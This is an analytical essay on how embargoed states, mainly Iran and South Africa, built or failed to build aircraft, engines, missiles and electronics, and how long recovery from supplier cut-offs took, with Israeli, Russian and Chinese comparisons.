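In 2020 Iran's defence ministry claimed to make 70 per cent of the parts its aircraft and helicopters needed (Frantzman 2020, *Iran Maintains Local Arms Industry despite Embargo*). That is at the top of the range of outside experts' estimates of the share of aircraft spares Iran can make, which the American Iranian Council gives as 15 to 70 per cent. Such a wide range suggests that people are counting different things. The share could be measured by types of part, number of parts or value, and the results could differ because tyres, brackets and seals can make up most of the parts while engine parts and electronics make up most of the cost.

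Even if the 70 per cent figure is accurate, few overhauls could rely on Iranian parts alone. If an overhaul needs ten kinds of part and Iran has an independent 70 per cent chance of being able to make each one, the chance that it can make all ten is about 3 per cent (0.7 to the power of ten). At 90 per cent for each part, it is still only 35 per cent. Real shortages are less random than this. If the missing parts are mostly for engines and radars, a workshop may manage every simple repair and still need foreign or cannibalised parts for every difficult one.

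In February 2025 Rear Admiral Habibollah Sayyari, a deputy commander of the regular forces, claimed that Iran made over 90 per cent of its own defence equipment and no longer asked foreign countries for any, according to The Jerusalem Post. The figure could be accurate if it describes what the forces acquire in a year. Iran imported very few arms between 2017 and 2021, all of them from Russia, so nearly all its new equipment must have been Iranian. By that measure, an embargo that stops a state from buying fighters raises its self-sufficiency, even though its air force gets weaker. The measure would also exclude most of the combat aircraft Iran was flying in 2025, which it had acquired decades earlier.

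The figure also depends on what officials call home-made. Sayyari included "multiple types of aircraft" among Iran's products, which presumably means that a rebuilt American F-5 counts as Iranian. A missile assembled in Iran from imported carbon fibre and sensors would count in full. Sayyari also claimed that Iran no longer sought foreign equipment, but later that year, in December 2025, it signed a secret $589 million deal for advanced shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, according to Dadpay.

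Iranian claims about quantity need similar care. Iranian media reported that the regular forces had received 1,000 drones in a single handover, but the television coverage showed only dozens, according to Binnie's *Iranian military takes delivery of large number of UAVs*. The rest may well exist.

### The June 2025 war and the return of UN sanctions

Iran's air defences failed early in the 12-day war that began when Israel attacked in June 2025. Bronk told the Financial Times that Israel could send fighters and even medium-altitude drones, which are slow and easy to shoot down, into Iranian airspace every day (*Israel and Iran size up war damage*, 2025). Iran's best long-range anti-aircraft missile, the Russian S-300, also performed poorly, according to Dadpay. Iran had ordered it in 2007 for $800 million and waited until 2016 for the last deliveries. The home-made radars and air defence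 systems that Sayyari had praised four months before the war did not make up for these failures.

Israeli videos from the 12-day war showed strikes on at least five F-14s, but at least two had been idle for some time. Iran's missiles had more effect than its F-14s. One hit Tel Aviv on 16 June and started a fire, according to KSAT's *Iran's military degraded by 12-day war with Israel* (2026).

In September 2025 the UN restored the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Japan then extended its export controls to machine tools, computer chips and drone parts that might have a military use. The European Union, which had restricted drone components and computer-controlled machine tools since 2023, added goods for shipbuilding and the oil industry. These controls had limited reach because they generally apply only to the first export, not to resale by a third country.

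The sanctions did not visibly slow missile production in the months that followed. Israeli officials estimated that Iran had around 1,300 missiles in June 2025 and 2,500 by February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, an increase of about 150 a month. Iran may have been using parts it had imported earlier, so eight months is too short a period to judge how the sanctions would affect production over several years.

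### Old aircraft and new missiles in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war with a joint strike by more than 100 aircraft, according to MP-IDSA's *Targeting Defence-Industrial Ecosystem*. Iran's air force made no major response, even in the first few days. On 2 March two Su-24s tried to attack targets in Qatar, and Qatari F-15s shot both down. If both had been through the Shiraz workshop, Iran lost about 39 working years of overhaul labour with them. At Isfahan, strikes destroyed two or three F-14s on the ground, along with at least ten other aircraft, probably Chinese-made F-7 fighters.

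The F-5 may have done better. Around 1 March, Iranian F-5s reportedly flew to Kuwait and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. NBC News first reported the raid in April, citing unnamed US officials who mentioned a single aircraft. In August Glen VanHerck, a retired US Air Force general, spoke publicly of three F-5s (Trevithick, 2026, *Iranian F-5s Bombing U.S. Forces In Kuwait*). Iranian state television also reported three and identified them as Kowsars. But the three men who said they had flown the mission described two aircraft, one of them a two-seater (Binnie, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). The figure of three may therefore have come from counting pilots rather than aircraft.

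The US military has not confirmed the raid, but it mentioned "attacks from Iranian aircraft" in a statement about American fighters that Kuwaiti forces had shot down by mistake (D'Urso, 2026, *Report Claims Iranian F-5 Bombed U.S. Base in Kuwait*). Some kind of raid therefore seems likely, though VanHerck retired in 2024 and may have been repeating press reports. If the raid happened, Iranian mechanics had kept at least one fighter from the 1970s fit for a long flight below 50 feet. It provides little evidence about the upgrades, because the pilots relied on flying low, keeping radio silence and dropping unguided bombs, which an unmodified F-5 could also do.

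Iran fought the war mostly with missiles and drones. By 1 April it had launched 6,770 of them, according to CSIS. It fired more than 2,800 at the United Arab Emirates alone between February and May, killing ten civilians and injuring hundreds. According to US government assessments reported in the press, Iran had 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles left but only 40 per cent of its drones. Its industry had supplied enough of both for more than a month of heavy fighting, but could not have supplied enough aircraft to do the same.

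### Bombed factories and quick recoveries

Between 2024 and 2026 the attackers also struck the industry itself, hitting more than 40 ballistic missile sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites, according to *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026). They concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and final assembly, and also hit plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium, and universities that helped design the weapons. Alma Research's *Airstrikes on Iran's Defense Industry Company for Aircraft Manufacturing* reports that satellite images showed damage to HESA's complex near Isfahan, which makes aircraft and drones.

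On 8 April, after the two sides agreed a ceasefire, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared Iran's defence industry "completely" destroyed. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, described less extensive damage the same day, according to TRT World's *Iran's defence-industrial base 'completely' destroyed* (2026). Asia Times, citing CNN, reported that within about six weeks US intelligence believed Iran had restarted production of Shahed drones.

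Israel had misjudged Iran's recovery before. The Jerusalem Post's account of the three rounds of strikes, with the latest production estimate from Croucher, gives this record:

| Strikes | Missile and industrial targets | Expected setback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20 | A year or more | Full missile production again by early 2025 |
| June 2025 | About 100 | Several years | Stock rose from 1,300 to 2,500 missiles by February 2026 |
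| February to April 2026 | Over 2,600 | Years | Up to 50 new missiles a month by November 2026 |

The account is more credible because Israeli officials were admitting that their own forecasts had been wrong, although they could have an interest in exaggerating the threat. The third recovery is clearly weaker than the other two. A Western official described 50 missiles a month as about half the pre-war rate, which implies that Iran had been making about 100 a month. The Israeli stock estimates imply 150.

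Lamson argues that Iran is mostly assembling missiles from finished components it stored before the war, and has not rebuilt the factories that make those components. He thinks the stored parts could be enough for hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones. At 50 missiles a month, parts for 1,000 would last 20 months, so output in late 2026 cannot show whether the factories have recovered. By contrast, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* cites Western intelligence assessments that Iran preserved key weapons factories. Production that continued well into 2028 would be much stronger evidence for that view, unless Iran had found a new source of imported parts.

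In November 2026 US officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, but they had low confidence in the underlying intelligence. An Iranian defence ministry spokesman had said in October that weapons production capacity was two and a half times its pre-war level, according to Press TV's *Weapons production capacity reaches 2.5 times pre-war level* (2026). That might be true of some simple weapons, or of capacity that Iran is not using, but it is very hard to believe for ballistic missiles.

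### Did sanctions build the industry or distort it?

Iranian officials say sanctions forced the country to become strong. State broadcaster Press TV's *National Defense Industry Day* (2026) argues the same and claims complete self-sufficiency in missiles and drones. That claim is false, because Iran imports chemicals, sensors and machine tools. The American Iranian Council, an outside group, also thinks embargoes forced Iran to make its own arms. It says the industry works with more than 3,150 firms and 92 universities but is "stunningly obsolete in many respects".

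Dadpay blames Iran's own government for the obsolete parts. He argues that it funded missiles and foreign militias with money that air defence and the regular air force needed. He writes that the IRGC boasted of its thousands of missiles, and nobody dared to ask who would protect the warehouses that held them. Before the 2025 war, The Jerusalem Post similarly criticised Iran's investments as "lopsided".

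Sanctions stopped Iran from getting support for its American aircraft, but they only partly explain its spending. The UN ban on major arms sales ended in October 2020 and did not return until September 2025, yet Iran bought little at first. American sanctions had weakened its economy, but it also wanted to stay independent of foreign suppliers, so the weakness of its air force was partly a choice.

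Dadpay, however, overstates the case when he suggests that a fraction of the missile budget could have made it much harder for Israeli pilots to reach Tehran. Iran had agreed to pay for the S-300 but waited nine years for it because the United States and Israel pressed Russia not to deliver. Once delivered, the system could not stop Israel's aircraft. More money would have bought more of the systems that Russia and China were willing to sell, and Iran's own factories had not shown they could make better ones.

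Iran protected many of its missiles by building and storing them underground. After the 2026 strikes buried the entrances to some of these sites, crews with bulldozers reopened them much faster than Israel had expected. Airfields, shipyards and steel plants were much harder to hide. By mid-2026 Iran had lost nearly all of its conventional surface fleet, and sunken ships were blocking several of the ports it would need to import new machinery.

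## What could neither country make, and who supplied it?

Neither South Africa nor Iran designed a modern fighter engine or put a wholly new fighter into service. Both also relied on foreign suppliers for advanced radars and much of the electronics that guide missiles. They got this equipment from friendly governments, private brokers and front companies, and Iran briefly got weapons and parts from the United States itself.

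South Africa's import figures give a rough idea of how far its recovery went. Batchelor and Willett's *Defence Industrial Adjustment*, published by SIPRI, cites figures from Armscor, the state arms corporation, showing that imports fell from 81 per cent of weapons spending in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1980 and 42 per cent in 1985, and were still at 42 per cent in 1989. These figures include foreign parts in South African products, but not foreign technology, machinery or staff. The Economist Intelligence Unit reported a figure of only 5 per cent in 1988. Armscor's is more credible, because it was released in 1994, when the corporation had less reason to exaggerate its independence.

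### Could South Africa build a jet engine?

In March 1989 the CIA wrote that Armscor did "not yet have the expertise or capability to build jet engines". In January 1990 it wrote that Atlas, Armscor's aircraft company, was independently manufacturing the Atar 9K50, the French engine of the Mirage F1. The agency had learned more about foreign help in the meantime, but Atlas can hardly have gone from no ability to full production in ten months. More likely, the CIA meant different things by building an engine in the two papers. It can mean assembling an engine from supplied parts, making the parts, or designing the engine.

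If assembly counts as building, the 1989 statement was wrong, because Atlas had been assembling engines for years. According to SIPRI, Rolls-Royce had licensed the Viper, which powered the Impala trainer, to the Italian firm Piaggio, which sub-licensed it to South Africa. Atlas then assembled the Atar 9K50 under licence for the Mirage F1s it put together between 1974 and 1977.

Atlas also seems to have made at least some parts. The CIA reported in 1990 that Atlas was still producing an improved Atar, lighter and more reliable than the original. South African engineers reportedly replaced the riveted compressor with a welded one and fitted new turbine blades, each grown as a single crystal of metal. Single-crystal blades better resist the slow stretching that ordinary metal undergoes when it spins in extremely hot gas. They are among the hardest engine parts to make, and it is unclear whether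 Atlas cast them or bought them.

Atlas probably did not make many complete engines. The air force later moved engines from its retired Mirage F1s to its Cheetahs, which would have made little sense if new engines had been plentiful and cheap.

There is no good evidence that South Africa could design a modern fighter engine. It secretly tried and failed to buy two newer French engines, the M53 and the M88. The changes to the Atar reportedly raised its performance by 10 per cent. If that means thrust, the engine would have produced about 17,500 pounds, giving a fully loaded Cheetah a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the MiG-23.

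The 1989 paper was therefore right about modern engines. It listed only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China as having successfully produced high-performance ones. The 1990 paper was probably right that Atlas could produce an engine from the 1960s, but Atlas may have used imported parts rather than building it "independently". Records of how many new Atars Atlas built after 1977, and where their parts came from, would show how close it came to independent production.

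South Africa did design one very small jet engine. A forum thread, *Various aviation projects from South Africa*, quotes the country's air force museum on the APA, a light, expendable drone engine that Armscor began in about 1977. Armscor built several prototypes before ending the project in the late 1980s. An expendable engine only has to work for a short time, so it avoids much of what makes a fighter engine difficult to make.

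### The Russian alternative

In 1990 South Africa began a project with Russia to fit its Mirages with a version of the RD-33, the engine of the MiG-29. Four engines reached Armscor before the UN lifted its embargo in 1994, according to Velovich, a journalist reporting from Moscow. The French had designed the Mirage around a different engine. South African industry fitted the new one to the Mirage F1 with help from Russian engineers, although the French had thought it impossible, according to Engineering News.

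The test flights went well. Velovich counts 74, while FlightGlobal reports 70 by a Mirage F1 and ten by a Cheetah. The next phase was to include 100 engines, but South Africa never ordered them. The head of the Russian joint venture complained that by 1995 Armscor was looking for a reason to cancel. He was not neutral, having lost a large sale, but Armscor had less need of the engine once it could buy new aircraft openly. Concise Aerospace reports that the project ended in 1997 for "political reasons" and that the partners later revived it.

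The trial is good evidence that South African engineers could adapt an aircraft to a modern engine. That is a different skill from making the engine, which Russia had done.

South Africa finally got a modern fighter engine by buying the Swedish Gripen. The Gripen's engine is a derivative of the American company General Electric's F404, which GE produces jointly with Volvo Aero of Sweden, according to GE Aviation's *South Africa Selection Sweden's Gripen Fighter Bolsters F404s*. Even Sweden, which was rich, faced no embargo and had long designed its own fighters, did not design this engine from scratch.

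### Iran's copies of a small American engine

Iran chose a much easier engine to copy. The J85, which powers the F-5, is a General Electric design from the 1950s, and the company built about 12,000 of them. The Washington Institute, which accepts that Iran's Owj engine is a reverse-engineered J85, says Iran began developing it in the mid-1990s. In 2016, Iran announced a company to make it. If the Owj is real, Iran took about 20 years to copy an engine that was already about 40 years old when the work began.

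Some analysts doubt that Iran makes the engine. StrategyPage's *A Bit Of Recycled Reality* (2019) argues that Iran's supposedly new engines are more likely to be reconditioned J85s. Thousands of J85s are still in use around the world, and Iran is good at smuggling old military technology.

Iran may not have needed to smuggle the engines. The CIA counted about 60 grounded Iranian F-5s in July 1984, each with two engines. Many of those 120 engines were no doubt worn out or stripped, but the eight or nine rebuilt F-5s that Iran is known to have produced needed fewer than 20. A flying Kowsar is therefore very weak evidence of a new engine. Iran could also be making some parts and taking the rest from old engines, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

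Copying parts is more plausible than copying whole engines. Iranian mechanics have reverse-engineered turbine blades for the JT8D, an American airliner engine, according to ch-aviation's *Iran reverse-engineers JT8D engine blades*. The head of the firm involved said a blade would cost $8,000 to make locally, against $22,000 for an imported one. The blades had not received official approval at the time of the report. That approval matters more than the price, because a blade with the right shape can still fail early if its metal is wrong.

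Iran also makes its own small engines. The Toloo-4 turbojet entered production in 2006, probably for cruise missiles (AIN, *Toloo-4 turbojet engine enters production*, 2006). Like South Africa's APA, it did not have to last long. A fighter engine has to survive hundreds of hours of rapid changes in heat and speed, and neither country has shown that it could design an engine that durable.

Turkey had General Electric's full support and still took 11 years to begin designing part of the J85, an engine that Iran was trying to copy whole without the maker's help. Turkey founded an engine company in 1985 with General Electric as a partner. In 1987 the company began assembling engines for F-16s, and it made 12 types of part for them. In 1996 it set up a design group, whose first project was one section of the J85's exhaust.

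### Radars and guidance electronics

South Africa could make simple missile guidance, but the CIA thought it had no electronics industry able to engineer the microelectronics that more advanced missiles needed. South Africa's ZT-3 anti-tank missile, based on an American design, followed a laser instead of using wire guidance, which had worked badly in the African bush. Even this missile closely resembled an Israeli one, according to the CIA. The missiles South Africa wanted most, for attacking Angolan radars and airfields, required the most sophisticated guidance.

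South Africa's government invested heavily in electronics in the mid-1980s, but this did not quickly remove the limit. Although West German firms or agencies helped it set up its first microchip plant in 1984, a chip plant is only one step towards a radar or a missile seeker. South Africa had bought Italian radars before the embargo, and the Cheetah's radars came from Israel. Few other suppliers could help, because many of the best Western systems contained American technology, and a country that resold it risked losing its own access to it.

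Iran had the same difficulty with equipment it already owned. In 1984 the CIA reported that Iran could buy some aircraft electronics, but usually indirectly and at inflated prices. Parts for the F-14 were almost impossible to get because only the United States had them. When Iranian engineers later modified the F-5 into the Saeqeh, they copied its systems one for one where possible and otherwise used Russian components, according to AIN (2019).

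### The Carver fighter

South Africa's most ambitious attempt to escape these limits was the Carver, a new fighter meant to start replacing its Mirages and British-built bombers in the mid-1990s. A former designer from Dassault, the maker of the Mirage, led the work. By 1986 Atlas had chosen a light, single-engined design about 16 metres long. Much of its structure was to be composite, to save weight and make the aircraft harder to detect on radar.

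The air force wanted the Carver to match the range and bomb load of the Buccaneer, a much larger British aircraft, and one Atar engine could not provide that. Atlas therefore switched to two engines. A second engine needs more fuel, and the extra weight needs a bigger wing and a stronger structure, so the designers had to start again. The change delayed the project by at least two years. In 1988 the air force ordered the Cheetah C to fill the gap.

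The Carver's design was nevertheless almost ready for a prototype by 1988, according to *Carver blast from my aviation past* by Bayou Renaissance Man (2016), who worked on one of the aircraft's subsystems. Many of the composite parts were not ready, so the prototype would have used aluminium and other light alloys. Atlas started building the prototype that year but never finished it.

President F. W. de Klerk cancelled the Carver fighter in February 1991, saying the country could not justify the expense in peacetime. The CIA expected South Africa to need at least 100 aircraft and put the price of even a fairly unsophisticated fighter at $20 million or more. By those estimates, the fleet would have cost at least $2 billion, excluding development, or about half of the country's announced annual defence budget.

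The war's end therefore explains the cancellation, but not all of the Carver's troubles. The redesign and the failure to obtain a modern engine both came while the project still had money and a strong military case. With another ten years of war and funding, Atlas might have put a twin-Atar Carver into service, a new aircraft with engines designed in the 1960s.

### The Rooivalk helicopter

The Rooivalk attack helicopter took 27 years to enter service. Atlas began work on it in 1984, when South Africa wanted a helicopter that could escort transports and destroy Soviet-made tanks in Angola. Designing new engines, gearboxes and rotors would have taken too long, so Atlas based these parts on those of the French Puma, which the air force already flew. Atlas first tested the cockpit and gun on a small converted helicopter, which flew in February 1985. The Rooivalk first flew five years later.

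The war was over by the time the Rooivalk was unveiled in January 1990. According to the CIA, a senior air force officer said at the unveiling that the helicopter would be tested but not produced. The project survived, partly because the army paid for it for a time, but the planned order fell from 36 helicopters to 12.

Atlas's successor, Denel, delivered the first production Rooivalk in 1998. Its electronics, advanced in the 1980s, were already ageing. In April 2005 only six of the 12 helicopters were available for testing, and the head of the air force blamed the delays on Denel's money troubles and loss of staff. In 2007 the defence minister promised another 962 million rand, about $137 million, to finish the work. The air force accepted the first five upgraded helicopters in April 2011. Until this upgrade, the Rooivalk could not fire guided missiles, which it had needed from the start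 to attack tanks.

Exports might have kept the production line busy, but the Rooivalk never won a foreign order. Potential buyers doubted that Denel would survive to support it. Its engines and rotor system also relied on French technology, and the French maker, which sold a rival helicopter, reportedly warned buyers that it might not support those parts. Atlas had saved years by building on the Puma, but this gave foreign firms influence over whether Denel could sell the Rooivalk.

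In November 2013 two Rooivalk helicopters attacked rebel positions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo while serving with a UN force. South Africa had designed most of the helicopter. Comparing it with the Carver suggests that a state can get a new aircraft into service if it keeps an existing engine and drive system, although the Rooivalk was also a smaller and cheaper project.

### Which CIA forecast was better?

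In a 1989 paper, the CIA expected South Africa to stay a step behind in military technology. In a 1990 paper that covered several of the same projects, the CIA expected the country to be able to produce a new generation of weapons during the coming decade.

| Project | March 1989 | January 1990 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fighter | A wholly home-built one almost certainly beyond Armscor | In design, part of the new generation | Cancelled in 1991 with no aircraft finished |
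| Attack helicopter | Perhaps possible soon, with many imported parts | Testing but no production, according to the air force | 12 delivered from 1998; in service in 2011 |
| Ballistic missiles | Poor prospects | Range over 500 km, likely in production by 1995 | Motor tested in 1992; programme ended in 1993 |
| Large warships | Navy hoped to build corvettes | Frigates possible if the government chose | Corvettes ordered from Germany in 1999 |

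The cautious forecast was more accurate about the fighter. It identified the engine as the biggest obstacle, and the engine forced the redesign. It also correctly predicted that an attack helicopter would depend on imported parts, though it was wrong to say "soon".

In 1989 the CIA wrote that South Africa had been unable to make the solid fuel that long-range missiles need. But in October 1992 a South African company successfully fired a large solid-fuel motor, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011). In June 1993 the government agreed under American pressure to give up long-range missiles. A Western diplomat said at the time that the country was about a year away from perfecting a rocket that could carry a warhead more than 1,200 miles.

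Foreign help may explain much of this progress. A spokesman for 16 South African weapons scientists claimed that 200 South Africans had secretly visited Israel between 1989 and 1992 to work on missiles. The scientists were threatening to reveal secrets in a dispute over unemployment benefits, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. But the CIA had also reported Israeli cooperation on the missiles.

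Peace and budget cuts prevented a fair test of either forecast. The 1990 paper warned that funding cuts could delay or shrink expensive projects, so the cancellation of the Carver does not refute it. The 1989 paper was about what South Africa could do without substantial foreign help, which the country never stopped getting. The evidence supports the cautious view on engines and fighters and the confident view on missiles. Iran likewise learned to make missiles but not fighters.

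### Why these things were so hard to make

Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb designers rely heavily on judgement they acquire by working with experienced colleagues. If all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the bomb, even if the documents survived. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are so complex that they are harder to copy than weapons were a century ago, despite espionage and global trade. One of their cases was China's effort to match American stealth fighters.

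South Africa's Atlas had technical information from the Lavi, Israel's cancelled fighter, but it still recruited hundreds of foreign experts for the Carver. It reportedly offered Israelis starting salaries of $7,000 a month, free housing and free or cheap flights home. The plan called for more than 4,000 engineers at its peak. The CIA pointed out in 1989 that even if Armscor stole the plans of an advanced aircraft, it would still have to make components it had never made.

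Iran's largely unsuccessful attempt to make engine parts for its F-4s is better evidence that tacit knowledge was missing, because the country was at war and badly needed the parts, and its depot had repaired these engines for years. A shortage of special alloys or machine tools could also explain the failure.

The tacit-knowledge argument is weaker when a state needs only an adequate weapon. Iran's drones are far less sophisticated than American ones but have still done a lot of damage. The argument is stronger for fighter engines, because a fighter with an inferior engine can lose a fight because of it, as the MiG-23's advantage over South Africa's aircraft suggested.

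Short production runs were a separate obstacle. If developing an engine and equipping a factory for it costs $1 billion, that adds about $83,000 to the cost of each engine in a run of 12,000, roughly the number of J85s. In a run of 250, enough for 100 twin-engined fighters with some spares, it adds $4 million. The embargo made this worse by closing many export markets. According to SIPRI, it also forced Armscor to hold up to four years' supply of some items it could not get at home.

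South Africa created an engine industry for diesels, where demand was large enough. In the early 1980s a state development corporation paid 350 million rand for a diesel engine plant near Cape Town, with German and British technology. The plant's engines went into almost all the army's vehicles over the following years. The government also put very high tariffs on imported diesel engines, so civilian buyers helped pay for the plant. Fighter engines had no comparable civilian market.

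South Africa's small manufacturing base raised costs further. Advanced weapons use hundreds of different metals and materials, and most South African factories were set up to make mining equipment and consumer goods. According to the CIA, Armscor officials admitted that they still imported some parts because these were cheaper. A country may therefore import parts it could make itself. South Africa often imported older or simpler parts because of cost, but it also lacked the ability to make modern engines and radars.

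### How outsiders filled the gaps

South Africa generally tried to buy technology and production methods instead of finished weapons. According to the CIA, its closest partners were in Israel and France, but it also hired foreign specialists, invested in high-technology firms abroad and used espionage. An Armscor official boasted in 1987 that the country could obtain any military technology it needed, although it had to pay in US dollars. However, it could not obtain the engine it needed for the Carver.

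Foreign companies inside South Africa were another source. In 1980 the country had between 2,000 and 2,500 multinational companies, according to SIPRI, though only about 1,000 remained by the mid-1980s. Much of the electronics they imported had both civilian and military uses, so these imports did not necessarily breach the embargo. South African law also let the defence minister order any firm, including a foreign-owned one, to make or sell goods for the government. When these channels failed, the arms industry turned to smuggling and to front companies that concealed the real buyer.

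In February 1997 Armscor pleaded no contest, accepting punishment without admitting guilt, to charges of breaking the American arms embargo. According to NTI, prosecutors said it had worked with the Pennsylvania firm ISC to smuggle restricted American goods and technology to South Africa between 1978 and 1989, a period covering most of the mandatory UN embargo. The court fined Armscor $1 million and a subsidiary $500,000, together about 0.2 per cent of the $700 million in assets that Armscor had held in the late 1980s. The fines came nearly three years after the UN embargo ended, much too late to stop the smuggling.

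Iran bought from a wider range of sellers. Between September 1980 and the end of 1983 it agreed to buy about $4.6 billion worth of arms, according to the CIA. North Korea sold it almost $1 billion worth and China more than $500 million. Syria and Libya together provided another $500 million or more, and some of Syria's sales paid off oil debts. Most of this was ammunition and Soviet-style equipment for the army, which several countries made. Iran had much less success finding parts for its American weapons.

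Private brokers were an expensive source of weapons for Iran. They often promised large quantities of weapons they could not obtain, hoping to disappear with the deposit. The CIA thought Iran had lost at least several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 1982. It also estimated that private sales came to no more than a few per cent of sales by governments. Five per cent of the $4.6 billion in government sales would be $230 million, so Iran may have lost more money to dishonest brokers than it spent on weapons that brokers delivered.

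In 1985 and 1986, the United States secretly sold Iran weapons while publicly urging other countries not to arm it. President Reagan's administration hoped the sales would help free American hostages in Lebanon. Israel made the first deliveries from its own stocks, with American approval, and the United States later supplied the weapons itself. Iran received about 2,000 TOW anti-tank missiles and spare parts for its Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. It also received 18 Hawk missiles but rejected them and sent most back. The sales became public in November 1986 and caused a scandal, partly because officials had used some of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

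The TOW missiles and Hawk parts did little for Iran's air force, because the missiles were for the army and the parts did not fit the F-4. But the Hawk parts may help explain why Iran's air defences improved in the last two years of the war, as Cooper and Bishop found.

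## How long does it take to recover lost support?

South Africa fielded its first rebuilt fighter about nine years after the mandatory embargo began, and Iran took longer to reach the same stage. Three other cases help show how typical those times are. Israel lost its main supplier of fighters when France imposed an embargo in 1967. Russia lost its supplier of warship turbines when Ukraine ended military cooperation in 2014. China's chip factories lost many of the foreign engineers who serviced their equipment after the United States introduced new rules in October 2022.

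The table gives the earliest date with reasonable evidence for each step, followed by roughly how many years after the cut-off that was. "By" means the step may have come earlier.

| State and equipment | Cut-off | First overhaul without the maker | First parts made at home | First upgrade in service | First original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, combat aircraft | 1977 | No date found | Before the cut-off | 1986 (9 years) | No fighter; attack helicopter delivered in 1998 (21 years) |
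| Iran, American fighters | 1979 | By 1988 (9 years) | Mid-1980s (6 years) | 1990s (11–20 years) | No fighter |
| Israel, French fighters | 1967 | No date found; probably before the cut-off | 1971 (4 years), disputed | 1975 (8 years) | No fighter; the Lavi cancelled in 1987 |
| Russia, frigate turbines | 2014 | No date found | Complete turbine by 2020 (6 years) | None found | Same turbine, in naval service in 2023 (9 years) |
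| China, chipmaking machines | 2022 | No date found | By 2025 (3 years) | By 2025 (3 years) | Production reported in 2026 (4 years), still in testing |

The recovery of overhaul is the hardest to date, although overhaul is one of the first things an embargoed state needs. Governments hold ceremonies for new aircraft, but seldom for the first engine a depot repairs without a foreign adviser. Even Iran's date is uncertain, because although its air base workshops did depot-level work by the last stages of the war with Iraq, some of the roughly 120 foreign technicians the CIA counted in 1984 may still have been helping.

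### Nine years or twenty-two?

The first Cheetah appeared in 1986, nine years after the UN embargo became mandatory, 22 years after South Africa obtained the licence for its Impala jet trainer, and only three years after Atlas began rebuilding the first airframe.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different periods. An experienced company with Israeli help took three years to do the job. The air force waited nine years after the mandatory embargo. A country without an aircraft industry should expect something closer to twenty-two years, though that is probably too long because it counts from the 1964 licence, which was for building a trainer, not for rebuilding fighters.

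The other cases are also ambiguous because related work began before the restrictions. Israel's Kfir fighter entered service eight years after the French embargo, but 15 years after Israel began building a French jet trainer under licence. China began producing an advanced lithography machine less than four years after the American rules, but one of the firms that contributed engineers had been working on lithography since 2002.

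Counting from the cut-off therefore makes recovery look fast for a state that had already learned much of the work. The cut-off can also be too early a starting point. France stopped delivering fighters to Israel in June 1967 but did not extend its ban to spare parts until January 1969. Counted from the loss of parts, the Kfir took six years.

### Israel and the disputed Mirages

In September 1966 Israel ordered 50 Mirage 5 fighters, a simplified version of the Mirage III, from the French company Dassault. Israel had suggested replacing the radar with extra fuel because Middle Eastern skies are usually clear. President Charles de Gaulle blocked delivery on 3 June 1967, two days before Israel went to war with its neighbours. Dassault finished the aircraft by 1968 and Israel paid for them, but France would not release them. Late in 1969 Israel reportedly asked to move the aircraft to Corsica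 for winter training. French officials became suspicious when it also asked for long-range fuel tanks, and Israel eventually accepted a refund.

Israel's state aircraft company, IAI, was well placed to respond because it had overhauled military aircraft since the 1950s and built the Magister, a French trainer, since 1960. The air force received IAI's Nesher, a near copy of the Mirage 5, in 1971 and the Kfir, which had an American engine, in 1975.

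Historians disagree about who built the Nesher. According to the official account, Israel made it from a complete set of blueprints. According to other accounts, France and Israel secretly resumed cooperation, and the French air force sent Israel 50 Mirage 5s in crates and kept the 50 embargoed aircraft for itself. The French air force did take over the embargoed aircraft, but this fits both accounts, since France had 50 new fighters and no buyer. The total of 51 Neshers is close to the original order, but Israel would have wanted about that many in either case.

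The timing gives some support to the claim that the French helped. Four years is very fast for a company whose only previous jet was a light trainer to go from an embargo to a supersonic fighter. South Africa's Atlas took three years after signing its Mirage agreement just to begin assembling aircraft from imported parts. Assembly from crated French parts would easily explain how quickly the Nesher was built, but so would a smaller supply of French components.

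The dispute over the secret shipment matters less for the Kfir. Israel built more than 200 of them, too many to have come from one shipment, so IAI could clearly make Mirage-type airframes by the later 1970s. If the shipment did happen, the first Israeli-made airframes date from about 1975, which doubles the recovery time from four years to eight.

Israel still relied on a foreign supplier for part of the Kfir, though a different one from before. The aircraft's American engine, the J79, also powered the F-4s that Israel had begun to receive in 1969, so the air force already had parts and trained mechanics for it. But the engine gave Washington a veto over Kfir exports. The Nesher was easier to sell, and Argentina bought 39 between 1978 and 1980.

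### Russia's warship turbines

Russia's case is simpler than a general embargo because it lost one supplier of one difficult component. Its new Admiral Gorshkov-class frigates used gas turbines from Zorya-Mashproekt, a company in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, a Russian engine designer complained in The Moscow Times' *Construction of Russian Next Generation Warship Delayed by Ukraine Export Ban* that Ukraine was withholding turbines Russia had already paid for and that work on the second frigate had stalled.

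The government assigned Saturn, an aircraft engine company, to replace them. In June 2015, Russia's state shipbuilder expected Saturn to start supplying turbines in late 2017 or early 2018 and the first frigates with Russian engines to be ready in early 2020, according to PortNews' *Frigates with Russian power plants to be delivered by USC* (2015).

Saturn was at most two or three years late. The frigate *Admiral Golovko* was floated out in 2020 with an all-Russian power unit, according to the state news agency TASS (2021). TASS also reported that the manufacturer had delivered its fourth unit, for another frigate of the class, by August 2021. The navy commissioned the *Golovko* in December 2023, more than nine years after the cut-off and nearly four years later than planned.

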